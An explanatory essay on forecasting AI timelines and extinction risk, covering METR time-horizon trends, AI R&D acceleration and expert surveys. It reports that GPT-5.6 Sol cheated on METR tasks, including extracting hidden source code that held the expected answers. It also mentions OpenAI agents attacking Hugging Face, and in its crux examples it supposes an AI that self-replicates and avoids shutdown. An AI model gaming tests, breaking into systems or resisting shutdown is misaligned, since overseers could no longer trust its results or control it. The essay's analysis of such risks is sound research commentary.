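*AI 2027* also treats superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, as a serious possibility. One reason is that an AI system that can already plan and correct its own mistakes over a year may need few new skills to work for two. Another is that better AI could speed up AI research. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time, *n* doublings take 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. AI then reaches a horizon of one working year about a year sooner, in spring 2028, and three working years only a couple of months later. The total never exceeds 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in July 2029, meaning that AI could do a task of any length as reliably as required.

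METR's original measurements aren't enough to tell which of these two curves is right. METR found that an exponential fitted the data to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which is one kind of superexponential. But a curve in which each doubling takes only slightly less time than the last looks almost exponential at first. In August 2025, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) argued that GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes was strong evidence against the *AI 2027* curve, which reached four hours by the end of 2025. Mythos Preview reached four hours only a few months later than the curve did.

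People outside the AI Futures Project also use its approach. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions that one of its researchers had published a simplified version of the project's model, which forecasts near-complete automation of AI research. Such models make their assumptions easy to see and change, but someone still has to choose the required horizon.

### From an automated coder to a catastrophe

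Even a correct date for the automated coder is only the date when AI reaches a certain capability. To turn it into a date for mass death, a forecaster has to estimate several more steps, and measured trends provide very little evidence about them. The two invented forecasters below each give a probability for every step, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Worried forecaster | Sceptical forecaster |
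| --- | --- | --- |
| AI automates coding by 2030 | 80% | 40% |
| Automated coding makes AI research much faster | 80% | 40% |
| Faster research produces superintelligence by 2035 | 70% | 30% |
| People lose control of it, or someone misuses it | 50% | 20% |
| Defences fail to prevent mass death | 60% | 20% |
| All five happen | 13% | 0.2% |

The two differ by at most a factor of three on each step, but by a factor of 70 in their final answers. The time horizon helps estimate the probability in the first row. If a new measurement led the sceptic to raise that estimate from 40% to 80%, her final figure would rise to only 0.4%, so she could accept everything METR has measured and remain a sceptic.

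Multiplying steps like this can also make a risk look too small. Someone who splits one vague worry into ten steps and gives each a 70% probability ends up with about 3%, and may have overlooked how strange and dangerous the world would already be after the first nine steps. The table also covers only one route to catastrophe. A group that used AI to make a pandemic virus wouldn't need superintelligence, so a full estimate would add the probability of other routes.

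### The limits of the tasks

METR is running out of tasks long enough to measure further progress. Of its 228 tasks, METR estimated that 31 would take a person at least eight hours, but it had timed people on only five of those and used estimates for the rest. Measuring a month-long horizon properly would mean hiring skilled people to work for a month on each of many tasks, and some of those people would fail. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* noted that even the existing, incomplete set of human timings had taken several researcher-years.

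Models have also started to cheat on the tests. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting such runs as successes would overstate what the model can do without cheating, but counting them as failures might understate what it could do if it tried to solve the task properly.

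Errors in the human timings affect the trend less than they affect the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for people who failed and for times that METR had only estimated. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, which would move the dates above by almost five months in either direction if horizons double every four months. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also affect the doubling time.

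*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique, also finds that how long a task takes humans predicts fairly well how hard it is for AI, apart from a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. The measurement therefore seems to capture something real about software tasks, but it's harder to say whether the trend continues beyond the longest tasks tested.

METR released an update on 20 November 2026 with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

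### Fifty per cent or eighty

A 50% success rate is enough for some purposes. A hacker who can easily try a hundred times only needs to succeed once. But if a project has ten steps that must all succeed, and nobody checks the work in between, a model that succeeds at each step half the time will finish about one project in a thousand. At 80% per step, it would finish about one in nine.

The horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, stressed the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. If an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its success rate falls exponentially with the task's length, and its 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. GPT-5's 80% horizon was less than a fifth of its 50% horizon, and Mythos Preview's was about a quarter.

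If the worked example required 80% success, it would start from four hours instead of sixteen, which adds two doublings. At the four-month rate, AI would complete tasks that take a person a working month around the end of 2027 instead of in spring 2027. It would reach 500-hour tasks, or about three months' work, in July 2028. Chan and colleagues mentioned a similar date, mid-2028, for months-long research projects, although they may have calculated it differently.

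METR replies that the two horizons have grown at similar rates, so a stricter requirement delays the date without changing the trend. It expects the same to hold at 99% but can't check, because that would need a large number of very short tasks.

### Benchmarks against real research

Real work is messier than METR's tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* lists some of the differences that METR's own researchers identified. A computer can score every task, which limits how much judgement a task can require. The agents never have to coordinate or compete with other agents, and they face few limits on resources.

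Ramez Naam, a technology writer, gave the most detailed criticism of extrapolating from these tasks, using figures that AI companies have published about their own research. At 80% success, he found horizons of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for researchers setting ambiguous or impossible tasks. By his estimates, the horizons inferred from benchmark scores were 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's, and the horizon in the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high.

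Exponential growth can close gaps this large quickly. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 20 months at the four-month rate, and a factor of 100 takes a little over two years. Naam accepted this, and he also credited *AI 2027* with predicting a large gap between benchmarks and real work. Forecasters can allow for that gap by requiring a longer time horizon for the automated coder, which is one reason to set the requirement at years instead of a month.

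Naam's more serious objection is that the gap is growing. He found that OpenAI's horizon on real tasks at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If that continues, no fixed allowance for messiness will correct the forecasts.

OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that between March and October the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

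Both descriptions may be right. Drawing a logistic curve through each of those two pairs of figures, a very crude method, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, close to METR's trend. On the same curves, the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. On this reading, agents are quickly getting better at long tasks they used to fail, but their failure rate on short ones has barely fallen. People who think an automated coder must be reliable will side with Naam, while those who think a company can run several agents and keep the best result will put more weight on the 50% horizon.

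The failures also depend on the kind of work. OpenAI reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run its models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from her employer, the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined areas beyond software, such as self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential trends there but very different horizons, so progress in one area is a poor guide to when another will reach the same level.

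### Whether AI research speeds itself up

The shortest timelines depend on recursive self-improvement, which would make progress faster than past doubling times predict. The best public evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data.

METR found that scores on Anthropic's internal capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty, and thought the true speed-up could be anywhere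 from 1.3 to 3 times.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation from this report puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He considered the estimates consistent with what people inside the companies had been saying, but acknowledged that they could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

The pace of progress can double without continuing to accelerate. If it then holds steady, three years of progress at the old pace takes 18 months. If it doubles again over the following year, the same progress takes about 12 months. The METR report is evidence for the first doubling, but forecasters need a reason to expect the second. They also have to avoid counting the acceleration twice, because a doubling time measured on recent models already includes some of it.

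The faster pace could have other causes. Naam argued that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cited the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR, which ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in other inputs a company can buy. According to Infobae, METR itself also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

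Outsiders can't examine the evidence properly because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it had no confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

Chan and colleagues say that once AI does all of the research, progress will keep accelerating if returns to research effort are above 1. At Anthropic, people still use AI mainly as an assistant. In informal polls, employees who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but the company's measured progress had only doubled. Infobae notes that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain doesn't translate into an equal gain for the company.

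Such a gap could arise if AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose people spend 70% of a project writing code and running experiments, and 30% deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI makes the first part instantaneous but doesn't help with the second, the project goes 3.3 times as fast, and further improvements in coding won't make it any faster. Research would speed up without limit only if AI also took over the judgement, which is where METR found models weakest in its November tests.

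## Surveys of researchers and panels of forecasters

Numerical estimates for the later steps towards a catastrophe rely on judgement, and the people who issue public warnings may not be typical of their field. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers, told TIME that looking only at "the loudest five AI researchers on Twitter" gives quite a different picture of what researchers think.

A survey can show how opinions vary within a group, but not how large the risk is. Averaging many answers cancels errors that people make independently, but if most respondents share a mistake, a larger sample won't correct it.

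### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, Grace's research organisation in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The largest survey, in October 2023, had 2,778 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the survey went to people who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues, and that 15% took part.

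They asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Each gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve F_i(t) to each person's answers, giving the probability that machines reach this level by year *t*, and then averaged the curves:

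F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

On average, respondents gave a 10% chance of such machines by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 10% average could arise if every respondent gave 10%, or if a tenth of them were certain and the rest thought it impossible. The actual answers fell between these extremes and varied widely.

To measure the risk, the researchers asked every respondent to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median probability for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, and the mean was higher, at 9%, because a minority gave very high figures. Each respondent also answered one of three more direct questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

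| Question | Share giving at least 10% |
| --- | --- |
| High-level machine intelligence turns out "extremely bad" | 38% |
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 47% |
| AI causes it within 100 years | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 51% |

The range of 37.8% to 51.4%, which people often quote from this survey, runs from the lowest of these four results to the highest.

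None of the four figures is the share of researchers who expect AI to kill everyone. The direct questions include permanent disempowerment, which people could survive, and only one of them has an end date. The 1,321 individual answers to the general question ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026).

### How wording changes the answers

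AI Impacts asked some respondents about occupations instead of tasks, defining "full automation of labor" as the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The dates forecast for tasks and for occupations have been more than fifty years apart in every survey. They should be close together, because a job consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task can presumably do every job.

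| Survey | Every task (50% chance) | Every occupation (50% chance) | Gap in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Grace and her colleagues don't know why. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues undisrupted. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking hard about that job may well have led them to give a later date.

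AI Impacts told respondents in both cases to "think feasibility, not adoption", so the gap between the two dates should not include the time it takes to replace workers once the machines exist. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, nevertheless describes the later date as one that requires "economic deployment" as well as capability. Some respondents probably ignored the instruction. That would explain part of the gap, but it would also mean that they estimated when the machines would be adopted, which the survey had not asked.

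The dates also depend on whether respondents give years or probabilities. AI Impacts asked half the sample how many years it would take for the chance of high-level machine intelligence to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Their answers put the 50% chance 17 years away, in 2040. The other half gave the probability for fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and their answers put the 50% chance 34 years away, in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups. One possible cause of the gap is anchoring, in which people's answers drift towards a number they have just seen. Someone who sees "50 years" in the question may take it as a hint that such a period is reasonable.

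Wording has a smaller effect on estimates of the risk. Extinction caused by losing control of AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI, so it can't be more likely than the general case. Yet 51% of people asked about loss of control put the chance at 10% or more, against 47% of those asked the general question. Different people answered each version, and the difference is small enough to be chance, but the narrower question should have produced lower answers. Naming a specific way for things to go wrong can make a disaster easier to imagine, and therefore seem more likely.

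### The survey from December 2024

The fourth survey came out in September 2026, 21 months after researchers answered it. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian business press, gives its main results. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, about 10%. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 replies. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2047 to 2042.

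The median answer to the general extinction question rose from 5% to 10%, but a small shift in responses was enough to double it. Most people answer this kind of question in round numbers such as 1%, 5% and 10%, so the median is 5% if slightly fewer than half give 10% or more, and 10% if slightly more than half do. Pooled across the three direct questions, the share of respondents who gave at least 10% rose by four or five percentage points, from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in 2024. The lower response rate could account for some of that increase.

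Researchers can also come to expect advanced AI sooner without becoming more worried about it. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, but the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 48% to 38%. The 2023 survey covered six venues instead of two, though Grace and her colleagues found that researchers from the original two held very similar opinions to the rest.

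Earlier surveys may now be influencing later ones. Kauk asked 241 language models the general extinction question. Their answers centred on 10%, and Kauk suggests that these answers probably reflect expert polls and other material in the models' training data. Human researchers read those polls too, and one who has no firm opinion but remembers seeing "5%" or "10 to 20%" in the news can easily repeat that figure.

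### Who answers, and who doesn't

When only 15% of the people invited to a survey respond, the rest could in principle overturn any result. Suppose 47% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. The true share among everyone invited would be only 7% (0.15 × 0.47) if every non-respondent would have given a lower figure, and 92% if they all would have given 10% or more. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone isn't enough to determine where the true share falls between them.

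To reduce self-selection, Grace and her colleagues paid participants and gave few clues in the invitation about what the survey would ask. Most groups responded at similar rates. Only about 10% of respondents had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI, so the survey wasn't mainly a poll of people with a cause, but about 90% were giving estimates on a subject they hadn't studied closely. Those who had thought more about AI risks gave higher probabilities, which could mean that studying the subject makes people more worried or that worried people study it more.

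Critics distrust the survey partly because of where it comes from. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses it alongside effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has increasingly focused on AI as an existential threat. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also fund work on AI risk, paid for the 2023 survey. The funding would bias the results if it influenced the questions or discouraged sceptics from replying. The questions are published, so critics can at least check those for bias.

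A different survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), does provide evidence about non-respondents. It was sent in 2019 to everyone who had published at two leading conferences the year before. Respondents had lower h-indexes (a measure of how much a scientist publishes and how often others cite that work) than non-respondents and were more likely to work at universities. They gave a median probability of 2% to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 5% in the AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2022.

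The shortage of company researchers has probably grown, because AI Impacts finds its invitees through published papers and the leading AI companies now publish less at the venues it uses. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks its 2024 sample probably under-represents these companies' staff. Their opinions may well differ. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at frontier companies. A sample with more company researchers would better represent the people building AI, but given who tends to join these companies, its forecast wouldn't necessarily be more accurate.

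### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Survey respondents answer alone and usually never hear how others would respond to their views. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, gave people months to argue with each other. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes its tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It brought together experts, for their knowledge of subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and superforecasters, generalists with a proven record on short-range questions, for their skill at estimating probabilities.

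Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in teams of only experts or only superforecasters. The organisers later merged teams so that the two groups had to deal with each other's arguments, and they rewarded people for writing persuasive explanations. Grace and her colleagues give the resulting medians for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
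| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10.00% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% |

The AI experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters'. The intervals come from resampling the participants, so they show how much the median might change with a different set of similar people, not the range in which the risk itself lies. They are wide because only 59 participants were AI, nuclear or biological experts and only 15 were general existential risk experts. Another group of AI experts might have given a median barely above the superforecasters' or more than twenty times as high.

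News reports don't always mention that there were two groups. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI this century as "near 3 per cent", which is the AI experts' figure alone.

The superforecasters and the experts still disagreed after months of debate. Each group had some reason to trust its own estimate, and the tournament can't show which was right. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about politics and economics that resolved within a year or so, and a good record there may not carry over to a new technology or to the year 2100. The experts know the subject, but people who think a danger is large are more likely to make a career of studying it. Events can now be used to check the tournament's short-range forecasts, but not its forecasts of extinction by 2100.

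The organisers also found that estimates of small probabilities can depend heavily on how the question is asked. They asked college graduates to estimate existential risks from AI in different ways, and in one version they supplied example odds for other unlikely events. Answers in the two versions differed by almost a factor of a million. Without examples, people who think something is very unlikely tend to write 1%, because it looks like the smallest reasonable answer. The results can then show somebody who would have accepted "one in a million" as believing the risk is 10,000 times higher.

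Grace and her colleagues suggest that AI researchers may be less vulnerable to this because they work with numbers every day. They also point out that the researchers who had thought most about AI risks gave higher figures, which would be surprising if practice with rare events lowered estimates. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace defends the survey by pointing out that all four questions about extinction-level outcomes got similar answers. That is good evidence that small changes in the description of the event don't matter much. But all four asked for a percentage without listing the odds of other rare events, so the comparison doesn't test the change that affected the college graduates' answers so much.

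### The LEAP panel

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer new questions every month. "Expert" is meant broadly, and the 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 57 industry professionals, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets out a demanding definition. The system must be commercially available, and in every mainly non-physical occupation it must beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, while costing no more than five times as much as that professional.

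The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

The 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century, so the result does not mean that experts give AGI a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it arrives this century gives overall probabilities of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, passing 50% in about 2057. This conversion is rough because it combines medians that may come from different people.

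These dates are later than the AI Impacts date of 2042, although the panel's definition is easier to meet in two respects. Unlike high-level machine intelligence, the panel's AGI does not have to do physical work or be cheaper than people. The requirement that most of the panel agree might add a few years. But the definitions alone would tend to make the panel's dates earlier, so a good part of the difference must come from who answered or how the questions were asked.

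Asking forecasters what their panel will agree on can also confuse the people who report the results. A forecaster might think a scenario has a 30% chance and still predict that 10% of her colleagues will say it has come true. In an early LEAP report, the Forecasting Research Institute presented predictions of the panel's future opinion as participants' own probabilities of an event. Readers noticed, and comments on the institute's post *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute corrected both the report and the post.

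The panel expected slower progress than METR's trend implies. The median expert expected AI to succeed at eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and a four-month doubling time would take it to eight hours in early 2027. Experts therefore either expected the trend to slow sharply or gave it little weight.

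A later round covered catastrophe, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes as an event directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, gives the medians.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

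Both groups' figures roughly doubled when the institute told participants to assume rapid AI progress. The expert medians work out to between about 0.06% and 0.09% a year in each period. If the danger depends mainly on AGI, which the same panel thinks unlikely before 2039, the yearly risk should instead start near zero and rise. Some experts may have had nearer dangers in mind, such as engineered viruses, which participants mentioned among the ways AI could kill so many people. The experts may also have chosen small round numbers for each date.

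Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, measured how much of the spread in forecasts comes from disagreement. For a quantity that each expert forecasts with some uncertainty, the total variance has two parts:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' central forecasts

Across all the panel's questions, roughly half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty. That uncertainty would remain even if the experts agreed on every central forecast. A news report that gives only the median leaves out both the disagreement and the uncertainty.

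### Metaculus

Anyone can make forecasts on the website Metaculus, which combines them into a running median. Grace and her colleagues cite its median date for AGI as 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. By July 2026, Metaculus's question list showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI", with about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", with about 1,900.

Those two dates are four years apart mostly because the two questions differ in what the system must be able to do. Forecasters on the site choose which questions to answer, so people who find AGI interesting, and probably those who expect it soon, are likely to be over-represented. Forecasters can often see the current median before entering a forecast, so their forecasts aren't independent.

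### Comparing a median with an insider's figure

People at AI companies often give much larger numbers than these surveys. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, recently published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he considered absurdly high. Palisade acknowledged that the group was unrepresentative, because it had used its own contacts, people with something to say were the most willing to talk, and members of safety teams were over-represented.

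Some of the difference arises because the estimates answer different questions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that Irving gave no time horizon in the statement it cites, so his figure is closest to the general AI Impacts question, though that question also includes disempowerment. The paper also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. AI Impacts and the persuasion tournament didn't impose that condition, and someone who expects governments to act could agree with Williams and still give a low overall probability.

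A forecast depends at least as much on how the event is defined as on the condition attached to it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts on AI risk rated risks anonymously over three rounds and could revise their answers after reading one another's reasoning. Only nine worked at frontier AI companies. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that the experts gave a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years without further safeguards. This is more than thirty times the LEAP experts' 0.3% by 2030, but the 10% figure covers any harm involving over a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The botnet that Dario Amodei warned about would meet that definition if it did the damage he feared, even if nobody died.

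Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are also a poor guide to when AI might cause extinction. In reply to AI Impacts, a commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that AI could kill everyone before it could do every task or every job, so forecasts of those milestones are little help in predicting when the danger begins. A survey estimate of 2042 for high-level machine intelligence therefore neither contradicts nor supports Jacob Coxon's warning about the end of the decade.

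Some of the disagreement is real. Evan Hubinger gave more than a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within about ten years. Anyone who agrees with him must also give at least 10% on the broader general question, which has no deadline and also counts disempowerment. About half of the AI Impacts respondents gave that much in December 2024, so at most about half could consistently have agreed with him then. The true share was probably far smaller, because many who give 10% with no deadline would give much less for the next decade. Murphy and colleagues likewise found that the vast majority of LEAP forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were saying about imminent superintelligence.

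All of these surveys took place before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The LEAP panel answered a couple of months earlier, and the AI Impacts respondents a year and a half before that. Some respondents have probably changed their minds since, as Hinton did in 2023, but the published medians don't show how many or by how much.

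## Why experts disagree about the risk and its date

Surveys measure how much experts disagree about AI risk, but not why. They may disagree because neither side has properly heard the other's case, or because they expect different things of AI over the next few years. If the second explanation is right, it will soon be clear who was correct. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested both explanations by paying 22 people who disagreed strongly to spend two months working out why.

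### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to agree on what evidence would change each of their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion in the institute's 2022 tournament had barely changed anyone's mind. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never absorbed the arguments for worrying. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues therefore gave a smaller group more time, along with moderated video calls and sessions with outside experts. The journal *Risk Analysis* published the research in 2025.

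The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended or approved this group's experts. Because the organisers picked people who disagreed, the results can't show how common either view is.

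Everyone estimated the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years.

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI rather than to anything the sceptics had told them.

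The disagreement doesn't seem to come mainly from misunderstanding, since in a closing survey each side listed the other's best arguments much as the other side put them. Sceptics stressed that killing everyone is hard and that many things would have to go wrong in a short time. A concerned participant replied that survival also requires many things to go right. Each side was multiplying the probabilities of the steps in the other's scenario, which makes almost any scenario look unlikely.

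Adversarial collaborations in other fields don't reliably change minds either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had tried one reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave an answer too complicated to classify.

### Calculating what a crux is worth

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's estimate of the risk. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 candidates, most about whether an event would happen by 2030. They made quick forecasts on 33 and studied four in more depth.

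Suppose the event is that an AI system copies itself onto outside computers and avoids being shut down. These two forecasters are invented.

| | Worried forecaster | Sceptical forecaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of the event by 2030 | 30% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe if it happens | 34% | 5.5% |
| Risk of catastrophe if it doesn't | 14% | 0.5% |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 20% | 1% |

The last row is calculated from the others. The worried forecaster's current estimate is 0.3 × 34% + 0.7 × 14% = 20%. It would rise by 14 points if the event happened and fall by 6 if it didn't, so the average size of the change, weighted by probability, is 8.4 points. The sceptic's estimate would change by only 0.9 points on average, although it would rise more than fivefold if the event happened.

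Rosenberg and colleagues wanted a measure that would count such a rise as important, so they used a logarithmic scale. If *c* is the chance of the event, *p* the current risk, and *p₁* and *p₀* the risk with and without the event, the value of the information is

V = c × D(p₁, p) + (1 − c) × D(p₀, p)

where D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)). They then divide V by the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. By this measure, the invented event is worth about 5% of certainty to the worried forecaster and 11% to the sceptic.

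A second calculation measures how much learning the answer would narrow the gap between the two forecasters. They are 19 points apart now, and would be 28.5 points apart if the event happened and 13.5 if it didn't. The worried forecaster, who gives the event a 30% chance, expects an average gap of 18 points. The sceptic, who gives it 10%, expects 15. Taking the midpoint of these two figures, the crux would close about 13% of the current gap on average. Each expects the gap to shrink because each expects events to prove the other wrong. If they agreed on the chance of the event, neither would expect the gap in percentage points to change on average.

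The real cruxes narrowed disagreement less than the invented one. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI system could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. In the median pairing of a sceptic with a concerned participant, learning the answer would narrow a gap of 22.7 points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. Some of this limit is unavoidable, because a person who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance that she will later put it at 1%. The participants also judged each event separately, so several surprises together might move them much further.

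### What would change their minds

The two groups mostly cared about different questions. These are their median estimates of the risk under each outcome.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned, if it happens | Concerned, if not | Sceptics, if it happens | Sceptics, if not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR or a similar group finds those abilities | 25% | 23% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 6% | 32% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
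| Superforecasters change their minds | 28% | 17% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Major powers go to war | 40% | 19% | 0.2% | 0.12% |

Both groups would give close attention to their own peers' views. That may be reasonable, since a trusted colleague who changes her mind has probably learned something, but it also means each group's opinion depends partly on what its own members already think.

Ordinary progress in AI had surprisingly little effect on estimates of the risk. The sceptics gave a 70% chance that AI would reach the study's coding milestone by 2030, slightly more than the concerned group did, and their median risk was 0.12% whether or not AI reached it. Faster economic growth in the United States before 2030 also would not change the estimate of the median person in either group. Sceptics wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. The attack that OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face in July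 2026 is closer to such a demonstration than anything available in 2023, but it was a break-in at a company, which is different from surviving an attempt to switch the agents off.

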